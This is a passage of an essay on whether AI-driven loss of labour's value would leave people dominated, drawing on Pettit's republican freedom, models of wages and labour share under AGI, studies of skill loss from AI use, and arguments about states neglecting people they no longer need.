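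Pettit separates two reasons to worry about such power: the employer might use it, and the employer has it at all. The first worry shrinks as the employer becomes more trustworthy, but the second remains however kind the employer is. Not every power over others is serious enough to make them unfree, though. Pettit is concerned with basic liberties, such as choosing where to live and whom to associate with. He suggests that people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

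*Digital Domination* (2025) describes republican freedom as "antipower", the ability to exercise power in return over those who govern one's life. Leverage is similar but does not guarantee freedom, since the skilled Roman slave had some leverage and was still dominated. People can also lose the leverage of work without losing their freedom. On Pettit's account, a citizen with no work to withhold could be free if the law protected her basic liberties and citizens could control the state through elections, courts and protest. Pettit even says that the state may need to support people whose skills a new technology has made redundant.

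It could lead there, however, if officials obeyed the law only because citizens could force them to. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, calls the capacity to overthrow a government the ultimate check on its power. He is writing about superintelligent AI, which he thinks would dominate people however friendly it was, just as "the pets of kind owners are still pets". But his point about governments applies equally to human rulers with loyal machines. If he is right, constitutional rights offer little protection once citizens cannot resist a government that ignores those rights.

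The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that Pettit's standard makes everyone unfree, since any large enough group could unite against anyone. Pettit replies that a group that might form does not yet have power over anyone. By the same reasoning, a company that might one day control a robot army does not dominate anyone today, though people have good reason to stop it from getting one.

Luck (2024) objects in *Freedom, AI and God* that domination by the right agent may be worth accepting. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to attack every civilisation capable of rivalling it. In one version, a friendly AI has the power to stop humanity and does so. In the other, it cannot act against humanity's interests. Luck prefers the first. This is a good reason to think other things can matter more than freedom from domination, but it does not show that domination is harmless.

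### If only welfare counts

Someone who thinks that only welfare (how well people's lives go) matters would reject Pettit's claim that unused power is bad in itself. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Nora's husband Torvald has legal power over her. If he never used it, and it never worried her or changed what she did, it would not reduce her welfare. But someone with this view can still accept the instrumental argument, because future mistreatment would reduce welfare. That argument therefore does not depend on any special theory of freedom.

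Welfare also includes more than income. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. About a third valued their work mainly for its own sake, 23% for the company of others and 17% for status. A state that replaced everyone's wages might still leave many people without purpose or company. However, respondents were imagining leaving work while others kept their jobs. If nobody had a job, people might feel less ashamed of not having one, and their friends would be free during the day.

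The loss of purpose and company comes from losing work rather than leverage. Someone with a pleasant job that their employer provided out of charity would still have purpose and company, but would have nothing to bargain with.

### The aristocrats who stayed rich

At least one large group in history has lost power without most people regretting it. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* points out that Europe's landowning aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, and lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Land mattered less as factories and railways created new fortunes, many of which went to newcomers. The post presents this as a warning to people who expect to live off their shares in an AI economy.

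In a reply to the post, Matthew Barnett agrees that humans will probably lose power but doubts that this must be bad. Aristocrats as a class lost their hold on society, but many gained from industry as individuals, and some became industrialists. Because the economy grew, other people could gain without lowering the aristocrats' standard of living.

The British evidence partly supports him. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, the average wealth that peers left at death, in today's money, fell from more than £20 million early in the twentieth century to about £5 million after the Second World War. It then recovered to nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. Despite these losses, peers on average stayed among the richest 1% of the population. Other elites did much worse. Commenters on the post mention the French royal family and China's Qing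 dynasty, both overthrown in revolutions.

The comparison is less reassuring for ordinary people than for the rich. A British lord who lost control of Parliament still had the protection of the courts and could invest or take a job, so in effect he became a wealthy citizen. Ordinary people are already citizens, so if they lost their leverage they would fall below that position, and they would have no estate to live on.

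It also matters who gains the power. The decline of the aristocracy freed tenants and labourers from landlords who had dominated them, so Pettit's view gives a reason to welcome it. If AI gave a few owners power over everyone else, more people would be dominated. Barnett considers a different outcome, in which AI systems themselves gain influence and deserve moral concern, much as human children do. Whether that would be good depends on whether such systems have interests that matter and on how they would treat people. The aristocrats' history shows that a group can lose relative power without ruin, and that other people may be better off for it.

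### Comfortable dependence

Three cases in which people live well at somebody else's discretion help to separate these views.

| | Harm if only welfare counts | Further harm if domination counts |
|---|---|---|
| **A pensioner whom an official chooses to pay** | The chance that the payments stop | Dependence on the official's will |
| **A child with good parents** | The chance that the parents become careless or cruel | Some domination, which good care may justify |
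| **A rich population under a kind ruler** | The chance of a bad successor | Dependence on the ruler, even while she is kind |

Two hypothetical pensioners each receive $2,000 a month. The first can go to court if the money fails to arrive. The second relies on an official who decides every month whether to pay, and who has always paid. If the official is certain to continue and neither pensioner worries, their welfare is the same. Pettit would still say that only the second is dominated, although neither does work that the state depends on. Real pensioners in democracies are usually closer to the first, and they also have votes.

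A young child with loving parents has very little leverage, but almost nobody thinks the child is in a bad position. Gheaus (2021), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, argues that even good parents dominate their children to some degree, because they could use their power against the children's interests. Removing that power completely would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Gheaus would therefore reduce it and divide it among more adults, for instance through compulsory day care and a kind of secular godparent for every child. She would accept some loss in children's other interests to achieve this, whereas someone who counted only welfare would not.

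Parents' power also serves to prepare children for independence, a purpose that an employer's or ruler's power over adults lacks. Gheaus thinks children have an interest in becoming able to run their own lives, and in making more of their own decisions as they grow. Adults who depended permanently on the owners of AI would already have this ability, and nobody would be preparing them for independence. Children's dependence on their parents therefore does little to justify that kind of dependence.

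The kind ruler is a harder case. Suppose life under her scores 100 points a year, while life under an ordinary elected government scores 90. Nobody can remove her, and she will rule for 20 more years. After that, there is an 80% chance that all later rulers will be just as kind, and a 20% chance that they will be cruel and life will score 20. The expected score after her death is therefore 84. Compared with an elected government, people gain 200 points over her 20 years, then lose an average of 6 points a year. About 33 years after her death, the losses outweigh the gains. Someone who counts only welfare, and cares equally about people who will live later, should therefore prefer the elected government. If the chance of cruel successors were below 12.5%, that person should prefer the ruler.

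Pettit would object to the arrangement even while the kind ruler lived. Her subjects would have reason to defer to her and to flatter anyone who might succeed her, and that could make their lives worse too. If every successor were certain to be kind and nobody felt a need to flatter them, the only remaining objection would be to the dependence itself. Many people would probably still hesitate to live there, but it is hard to know whether this is because they value freedom for its own sake or because they doubt that the successors' kindness could be certain.

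## Whether human work and skill will keep their value

People would depend on a kind ruler or a generous company only if their own work no longer gave them much bargaining power. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models how wages would change if developers built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with enough computing. He concludes that wages could stay as high as they are now while workers' share of national income fell to nearly zero.

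### Wages when computing can do every job

In the model, every job takes some computing to replace, and some jobs take far more than others. For physical work, computers control machines. Total computing is limited at any moment but keeps growing.

Restrepo calls work essential, or a "bottleneck", if continued economic growth requires either more of it or an ever higher price for it. Energy and food production are likely examples. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, is valuable but inessential, because the economy can grow without more of it.

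As computing grows, firms end up using it for all the essential work. If food were grown only by people, it would become scarce compared with everything computers made, and its price would rise until using computers on farms became profitable. Some inessential work may still be done only by people, but only where their wages are too low to make replacing them worthwhile.

An hour of someone's work is then worth at most the computing it saves. If replacing a bookkeeper for an hour takes computing that could otherwise produce $30 of output, no employer will pay the bookkeeper more than $30 for that hour. The wage stays above zero because computing is scarce and has other uses.

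In the simplest case, where all work is essential, total output approaches *A*(*Q* + *H*). Here *Q* is the economy's computing, *H* is the computing it would take to replace every worker, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. Total wages are *AH*, so the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). As *Q* grows, this share approaches zero, but total wages stay at *AH*. If replacing one worker takes computing worth $50,000 a year, the figures are:

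| Computing per worker, measured in workers it could replace | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
| 9 | $500,000 | $50,000 | 10% |
| 99 | $5 million | $50,000 | 1% |
| 999 | $50 million | $50,000 | 0.1% |

The share may take a long time to fall this far. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and that the world's AI chips together performed about 10²¹ in 2023. On those figures, the chips had the computing power of between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match eight billion people, computing power would have to double every year for 16 to 23 years. But software may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job, which would bring the date closer and lower the wage.

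### Why wages need not fall

Restrepo argues that AGI could not reduce total wages below their earlier level. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a region without AI, where they could work as they did before and produce as much as they used to. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, the move would increase total output, which is impossible if markets already use everyone's labour efficiently.

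This argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real region would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid its residents for both. Restrepo replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of these resources, and that even if it did not, total income from wages and land would still rise. That rise would help workers who own land more than those who don't.

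The result also concerns total wages, so individual workers can still lose a great deal. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise along the way. If it is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, pay can drop suddenly. Specialists whose scarce skill is the only way to do an essential task earn a premium, which disappears once software can do the task. OpenAI's shortage of computing power in September 2026 suggests that computing power is at least part of the constraint today.

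Wages could rise in the long run if AI also did scientific research. In an extension of Restrepo's model, better technology makes each unit of computing more productive, and the equations imply that wages rise in proportion. Labour's share of income still approaches zero, because the amount of computing also grows.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists expect people to keep their jobs because of comparative advantage. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as its advantage is larger for some goods than for others. People might gain from trading with machines in the same way.

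Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 100 reports or 10 care visits, while an hour of human work produces one report or one visit. The computer is better at both, but it gives up 10 reports for each visit it makes, whereas a person gives up only one. The person should therefore make visits, and the computer should write reports.

Each visit the person makes saves a tenth of an hour of computing, so nobody will pay more for the visit than that computing costs. If computing rents for $5 an hour, the person can earn at most $0.50 an hour, or $1,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. If it rents for $500, the limit is $50 an hour, or $100,000 a year. In both cases care pays up to ten times as much as writing reports, so Ricardo's advice about which job to take is sound, but following it doesn't guarantee a wage the person can live on.

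More data centres would lower the price of computing, while new and valuable uses would raise it. At a wage of $0.50 an hour, the carer might not even have a job, because training, insuring and supervising them may cost the employer more than the visit is worth. A minimum wage above $0.50 would also rule out the job.

If the care work were essential, computers would soon do some of it too. As computers wrote more reports, care visits would become scarce and expensive relative to reports, making it worthwhile to use computers for some visits. Restrepo points out that this is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which allows a large country to make both goods and set their relative price.

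### Physical and legal bottlenecks

People could earn very good wages as long as only humans can do some essential task. For example, suppose a house costs $100,000 to plan and $300,000 to build. If AI makes planning almost free, the price falls to about $300,000, more people want houses, and builders can charge more. Builders can keep charging more until robots can build houses at a competitive price.

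In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) divides workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to go out to look after people and places. He thinks AI threatens networkers most, because their work consists of receiving and sending digital information. Caretakers may keep their jobs longer, but they could face competition from former networkers. If many office workers retrained as nurses and plumbers, pay in those jobs would fall unless demand grew.

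Laws can also protect jobs. A hospital that must have a doctor approve each prescription has to employ doctors, however good its software is. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham replies that if AI could multiply output every year, the gain from evading such rules would become enormous. He also argues that an economy does not yet have AGI if it has bottlenecks that only people can clear, so such bottlenecks are no reason to expect AGI to have mild effects.

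Regulations can nevertheless last a long time. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, although most of the United States has allowed it for decades. The ban keeps attendants in work but does not make them well paid. A rule that only doctors may prescribe drugs is worth more to doctors than the petrol ban is to attendants, because the law also limits who can become a doctor. Lawmakers can repeal either kind of protection.

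### Whether people will pay for other people

Computing limits wages only where customers accept a machine in place of a person, and some may refuse however good the machine is. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (January 2026), the analyst Ben Thompson argues that "humans want humans". He expects people to prefer human lovers, artists and podcasters, and thinks plentiful AI art will make human art more valuable. He also expects new occupations to appear, as they did when farm work declined. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture. Two centuries later about 1% did, and the rest had moved to work that mostly paid better.

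The history of farming is good evidence that people find new things to do when machines take over old ones. But AGI by definition could do the new jobs too, so Thompson's argument depends mostly on the preference for people.

A mild preference can be surprisingly powerful. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell imagines consumers whose satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*), where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human-made goods. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one. But if *L* stays at 1 while machines produce ever more, people tire of extra machine-made goods, whose price collapses:

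| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending that goes to human-made goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Someone who already has a warehouse full of clothes and cars would rather have one concert ticket than a second warehouse full. If all consumers had this preference, the labour share would rise towards 100%.

Trammell nonetheless expects the share to fall, partly because other things besides work will stay scarce. People could instead spend much of their money on land, natural beaches and patented products, or on competition in which each side wants to have more than its rivals, as in war or advertising. In the United States today, mining makes up 1.2% of the economy, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%.

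Enjoying another person's work also takes time. People who go to a live play give up other ways of spending the evening, so if machines provide much better entertainment, they may decline even a free ticket. For the same reason, someone who prefers a driverless taxi gains nothing from being offered a free ride with a human driver.

Trammell's most important objection is to the table's assumption that machines only ever make more of the same things. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend most of their money on singers. Instead, inventors kept creating new goods. Similarly, many people still love Coca-Cola's original drink, but it fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today because other companies introduced so many alternatives. A 2023 study by Joachim Hubmer found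 that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Labour's share of the country's income still fell as the country grew richer, because businesses found new uses for capital.

Cunningham adds that people have spent two centuries replacing local tailors and musicians with catalogues and recordings. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a recording is still a human performance. But it shows that very few people can meet the demand for human work, which matters more to most people than the total demand. If audiences pay a fortune to watch Lionel Messi, labour's share of income may stay high while an average footballer earns nothing. Care, teaching and friendship offer better prospects because one person can serve only a few others at a time.

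### A smaller share of a larger income

Wages can rise even when the labour share falls. If output is $100 per hour of work and workers receive 60%, they earn $60 an hour. If automation raises output to $120 and cuts their share to 55%, they earn $66. With that smaller share, wages rise whenever output per hour grows by more than about 9%.

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that this has been the normal pattern. They estimate that workers' share is above the level that would maximise average wages in all 12 rich countries they studied, and that its decline contributed about 16% of the growth in American wages between 1954 and 2019. For the United States, they estimate that reducing the share by 1%, for example from 60% to 59.4%, would raise wages by 2.4%.

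The general point is safer than these estimates, which seem to depend on the units used to measure capital. In the simplest version of Autor and Kausik's equation, with $200 of capital per hour of work, cutting the labour share from 60% to 59.4% raises wages by about 2.2%. If we write the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars, the same cut lowers wages by about 2%. Autor and Kausik add a term fitted to past data, but it is not clear that this solves the problem.

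Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. If labor's share of income falls because a few companies have gained the power to charge more or pay less, they expect wages to fall too. In their theory, wages also do not necessarily keep rising as the share approaches zero. For any given amount of capital per hour of work, wages are highest at some share, and automation that pushes the share below that level lowers them.

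### Workers' share of income in 2026

Workers in the United States received 52.7% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the smallest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A year earlier, the first published figure was 53.8% (Fortune, 2026). By another measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which that share is below half. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

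The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation over that year, but output per hour rose 2.4%, so most of the gain did not go to workers' pay. That productivity growth is close to the 2.2% average since 1947. An economy in which computing had begun to do most of the work should be growing much faster.

Most of the decline in labor's share of US national income happened before modern AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Economists at the New York Fed found that the latest fall resembled earlier ones, both in how it followed the business cycle and in how much of it came from activity shifting between parts of the economy, in Liberty Street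 Economics' *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026).

In the October essay *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) expects AI to speed up the decline mainly by redirecting investment, rather than by replacing workers. He argues that spending on data centres is crowding out investment in housing and manufacturing. Data centres use an enormous amount of capital and employ very few people, so this shift reduces the demand for labour. He predicts slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, rather than mass unemployment. This effect could occur even if AI were bad at people's jobs. It should also weaken if the building boom ends, whereas the effect in Restrepo's model grows as computing accumulates.

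Other economists doubt that workers' share of income has fallen in recent years. Part of what a business produces goes to replacing worn-out equipment and paying taxes such as customs duties, and neither is income for owners. Suppose a business produces $100 of output, with $53 going to workers and $25 to these costs. Workers get 53% of the total and about 71% of what remains after the costs. If the costs rise to $27 and pay falls to $52, workers get 52% of the total but still about 71% of the remainder.

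The Tax Foundation, a think tank, subtracts both items and finds that labour's share in the second quarter of 2026 was within its historical range. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, corrects for the recent surge in customs duties and finds no decline since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The way business owners report their earnings also distorts the measured share. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, by Jared Bernstein, describes research that attributes about a third of the decline to skilled owners, such as doctors and consultants, whose income now counts as profit instead of pay.

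These corrections make the record low much weaker evidence that AI is already taking income from workers. They do not make workers better off, because the money employers spend on replacing equipment such as servers still does not go to their workers. For now, the figures fit both a continuation of the older decline and an early effect of AI, but companies attribute few layoffs to AI, which makes a large effect unlikely.

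### Why people might learn less

People may also reduce the value of their own work by learning less. Myerson argues that if AI lowers the premium employers pay for human intelligence, people will have less reason to spend money and years on education. Suppose a course costs $100,000 in fees and lost earnings and raises a student's pay by $10,000 a year for 30 years. At a 5% interest rate, the extra pay is worth about $154,000 today, so the course is a good investment. If AI cuts the gain to $6,000 a year, the extra pay is worth only about $92,000, and the student is better off not enrolling.

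Giving up a skill is not always a loss to society. Few people still weave cloth by hand, and hardly anyone sees this as a problem. The incentive to give up a skill is misaligned when other people would have gained from it. If the student's education also benefited others by $2,000 a year, for instance because educated people catch more of AI's mistakes, the course would be worth about $123,000 to society, but the student would still lose by taking it. An $8,000 subsidy would be enough to change the student's decision. Myerson proposes paying for such subsidies with a tax on AI.

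Employers have another reason to prefer machines, because a trained employee can ask for more money or leave. Suppose training an employee and installing an AI system cost the same, but training would add $15,000 a year to output and the system would add $10,000. If the employee could use the new skill to get a $12,000 raise, the firm would keep only $3,000 of the gain from training, so it would choose the AI system even though training adds more to output.

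Carvalho fears that this could become self-reinforcing. Google DeepMind's first AlphaCode program performed about as well as the median competitor in programming contests, and its successor in 2023 beat 85% of competitors. A school student who hears this may decide not to learn programming. If enough students do the same, the program might beat 95% of the next generation without having improved. Firms would then rely on it more, and the experience would help developers improve it.

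He adds that skills support one another. Someone who never learns mathematics may later struggle with economics, which gives them a reason to leave economics to AI as well. Myerson worries about places where so many people lose their jobs that children grow up without working adults to imitate.

The cycle is possible, but Carvalho's example depends on students competing against AI. Learning to program might pay more than before for someone who expects to work with AI, because a good programmer can direct several AI agents and notice when they go wrong. Employers also care about the cost and quality of the work rather than how many people a program can beat. If human programmers became scarce and firms still needed some of them, their pay would rise and attract students again, so the cycle would continue only if AI could do the work without them.

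### Whether using AI weakens skill

People can also lose skills, or fail to acquire them, by letting AI do the work. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Some students practised mathematics with only their books and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers. Compared with students who had only books and notes, those with the ordinary chatbot got 48% higher marks during practice, and those with the tutor got 127% higher marks. On a later test without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same as them.

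Adults learning a skill for work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant finished only slightly faster, and the difference could have been due to chance. On a quiz soon afterwards, they averaged 50%, while those who had worked without AI averaged 67%. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than people who had it write all the code.

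Experienced professionals may also lose skills when they work with AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth that can become cancer in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised experiment, so differences between patients or a heavier workload might explain some of the drop.

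None of these studies shows that people in general are becoming less skilled. The two experiments tested people soon after they used AI, and the harm depended on how they used it. A well-designed AI tutor can also teach better than a class. In a study by Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025), 194 Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor as from a well-taught class, and in less time. Getting worse at a task without AI may not matter much if the AI is always available and reliable, as when calculators weakened people's mental arithmetic, but it matters a lot if someone has to take over when the AI fails.

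The board game Go provides a longer record of what happens when AI overtakes experts. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions had changed little for decades, then improved noticeably after AI programs began beating the best players in 2016. Players studied the programs' games and tried more new moves of their own. But they had a strong incentive to keep learning because professionals compete against other people and may not use AI during a match. Bookkeepers have no such protection if their employers care only whether the accounts are right.

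## Whether states would neglect people they no longer need

Governments gain from people's work much as employers do, because people who earn more pay more tax. This gives governments an incentive to invest in people. Drago and Laine call the loss of this incentive the "intelligence curse". If they are right, a fall in the value of work could deprive people of schools, hospitals and pensions as well as wages.

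### How the curse is supposed to work

Drago and Laine argue that most rich states today have no single large source of income, so they tax what people and companies produce. A government can collect more if its people become more productive, which gives it a reason to build schools and roads, run honest courts, protect free speech and help people who take risks. These investments also make people richer and better able to demand more such investment.

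AI that replaced workers would remove the first step. Companies that build or use AI would earn most of the income, and governments would tax them instead of workers. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when ordinary states' revenue starts to look more like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's.

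A school would then earn the government nothing. Drago and Laine use this point to answer people who expect teachers to keep their jobs because parents prefer human teachers. Parents may well prefer them, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to pay their salaries.

They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries, its army and the rest of its economy, but AI and robots could do that work. A far-sighted ruler also prepares the population for other work because oil runs out or loses its buyers, but AI keeps improving, so rulers would have less reason to prepare. And a government that taxed AI companies to support its people might fall behind one that did not.

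### A model of public spending

A small model makes the argument exact, though its numbers are only illustrative. A government spends *g* on its people, who then earn a taxable income of 2*A*√*g*, where *A* measures their productivity. Because of the square root, each extra dollar of spending adds less income than the one before. At a tax rate *t*, the government collects 2*tA*√*g* and keeps a surplus of 2*tA*√*g* − *g*. The surplus is largest when the last dollar spent brings in one dollar of tax, at *g* = (*tA*)².

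Suppose *t* is 0.4, AI cuts *A* from 10 to 2.5, and voters or the fear of a revolt may force the government to spend at least 12.

| | Spending on people | People's income | Left over for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | 16 | 80 | 16 |
| **After AI, no floor** | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **After AI, floor of 12** | 12 | 17.3 | −5.1 |

Without a floor, people's productivity falls to a quarter of its old level but their income falls to a sixteenth, because the government also stops educating them and keeping them healthy. The floor lets them keep more than three times as much income.

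Before AI arrives, the spending floor has no effect because the government would spend 16 anyway. The budget wouldn't show whether the floor existed, and the government would have no financial reason to remove it. After AI arrives, the government would gain about 6.1 a year if it could ignore elections or make revolt impossible. The case for the curse therefore depends on whether the floor holds when a government first has a strong reason to remove it.

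Income from AI does not by itself reduce spending in this model. If AI companies paid the government another 1,000 a year, the government would still do best by spending 16 on people whose productivity was 10, because a school that pays for itself is worth building however rich the government is. Spending falls only when *A* falls. In Restrepo's model, wages stay as high as before while labour's share of income shrinks, so the government would have no reason to close the school. People would still lose leverage, because the 32 they paid in tax would be only 3% of the government's revenue and a tax strike would hardly hurt it.

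A government with limited funds might cut spending even if wages did not fall. If the last dollar it spent on data centres returned two dollars, it would want the same return from the last dollar it spent on schools. It would then spend (*tA*/2)² on schools, or 4 instead of 16. This is close to what Drago and Laine fear, but it applies mainly to governments that are short of money, and in their account AI companies pay governments a great deal.

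The model's most questionable assumption is that a government wants as much money left over as possible. That describes an absolute monarch better than an elected party, which loses control of the money when it loses office. If a party needs votes, revenue from AI gives it more to offer voters, and spending on them should rise. Drago and Laine think a strong democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, so the disagreement is mostly about whether democracy would survive.

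### Why elites gave people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote to prevent revolution. A promise of payments alone would not have been believable, because the poor could threaten a revolt only occasionally, for example in a slump or after a lost war, and they knew that the payments would stop once the danger had passed. The vote made the promise believable by giving them power over taxes even when they could not threaten a revolt.

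Suppose the rich can pay each poor person at most 10 a year, and a revolt would be worth 5 a year to that person. If the poor can threaten revolt in one year out of ten, payments average 1 a year, so the poor would rather revolt while they can. Giving them the vote would bring them 10 every year, which prevents the revolt. If they can threaten revolt in eight years out of ten, payments average 8, so the rich don't need to share power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state without extending the vote, while Britain and France extended it.

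The British record fits their account fairly well. Riots preceded the reforms of 1832 and 1867, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, although the First World War caused part of that increase. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also mattered, especially when women won the vote.

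Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that elites cannot take the vote back. If that is true, people in existing democracies should keep some protection from neglect even after the threat that won them the vote is gone. But their historical account includes an exception in France, which gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and lost its elected government to a coup the next year. Acemoglu and Robinson say that excluding people becomes harder once they have the vote and have formed parties. Much of that difficulty presumably comes from strikes and disorder, which AI might make less damaging or easier to suppress.

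People under dictatorships have more to lose from such a change. In the model, an occasional threat of revolt can win them the vote, but they get nothing if they can never threaten one. AI that made revolt impossible would remove this reason for their rulers to share power.

### When states needed millions of soldiers

Governments have also needed people to fight for them. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed, so an army of millions would have starved. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war, and some states could eventually mobilise a tenth of their population. Armies shrank again after about 1970, as precise missiles let states destroy distant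 targets with fewer soldiers.

The mass wars of the twentieth century coincided with higher taxes on the rich and a large fall in top incomes, and many scholars also credit them with the growth of the welfare state. This supports the idea that governments treat people better when they need them. The evidence on railways is stronger than the evidence on missiles, because Onorato and colleagues are less sure that missiles caused armies to shrink. Governments may have acquired missiles while planning for smaller armies.

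The end of mass armies is also a partial test of the curse, since it removed one important reason for governments to look after their people. If the welfare state had depended mainly on the need for soldiers, it should have shrunk after 1970. Instead, public social spending in OECD countries rose from roughly 15% of national output in 1980 to roughly 21% in 2024, according to the OECD. Ageing populations explain much of the increase, inequality grew in many of these countries, and governments still needed workers and taxpayers. But the record suggests that a welfare state can survive the loss of one of the needs that helped create it.

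### Surveillance and the threat of revolt

AI has already begun to weaken the threat of revolt in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared unrest in different parts of the country with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI. It used 9,267 incidents of unrest and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The purchases also encouraged further innovation, so MIT News describes a cycle in which repression and better AI support each other. Carvalho cites related work by the same economists, which found that China exports this technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

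These results show that AI can help a government suppress protest, but they do not show that officials who feared protest less then spent less on their people. China's government still needed workers and taxpayers, so it had good reason to keep spending on them. A better test would compare later spending on health and schools across places that bought different amounts of surveillance.

Revolt also depends on people expecting others to join in. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, argues that people in a city square, or watching the only television channel, know that everyone else has received the same message. People with personalised news feeds may all have the same grievance without knowing that others share it. Ova adds that people revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards, and only until they get used to it, which he estimates takes four to nine years.

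Suppose a sudden loss creates a grievance eight times as strong as the threshold for revolt, and half of any grievance fades every two years. People would stay aggrieved enough to revolt for six years. If the same loss came in sixteen equal steps, two years apart, the grievance would never reach the threshold. A government could therefore lower the floor on living standards without provoking a revolt if it did so slowly enough. But Ova takes his rates of adaptation from research on happiness, and people may not get used to hunger or eviction the way they get used to a smaller salary.

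Ova's own figures make it hard to believe his further claim that elites redistribute exactly as much as the threat of revolt requires. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. In 2019, before taxes and benefits, it was about 0.51 in the United States, Britain and Finland. After taxes and benefits, it was 0.395 in the United States, 0.366 in Britain and 0.273 in Finland. If fear of revolt explained the difference, rich Finns would have to fear it much more than rich Americans do. Political parties, voting systems and public opinion are more likely explanations, and they would not necessarily change if revolt became harder.

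### Elites who can live apart

Carvalho's argument about institutions starts from how social classes depend on each other. Even a feudal lord needed peasants, a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to grow his food and run his estate, and he lived among them and owed them customary obligations. The owner of enough robots would need none of these people. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and cotton and do its housework. The family no longer hires anyone or sells anything, so it pays no tax on wages, sales or profits.

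He expects elites in this position to undo public education, healthcare, pensions and unemployment insurance. He doubts that moral commitment would stop them, because he thinks empathy and a shared national identity come from contact between classes, and the family would have little contact with people outside its own class.

The feudal comparison supports Carvalho less than it first appears to. Lords depended completely on peasants and still held many of them in serfdom, so dependence does not guarantee good treatment. The self-sufficient family is also hard to imagine in practice. It would have to make its own computer chips, steel and medicines, or buy them from other owners in transactions that a government could tax. A government could also tax the family's land even if nothing grown there was sold. But the government would need the political strength to impose these taxes, and Carvalho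 expects AI companies to bargain hard over taxes once other revenue has collapsed.

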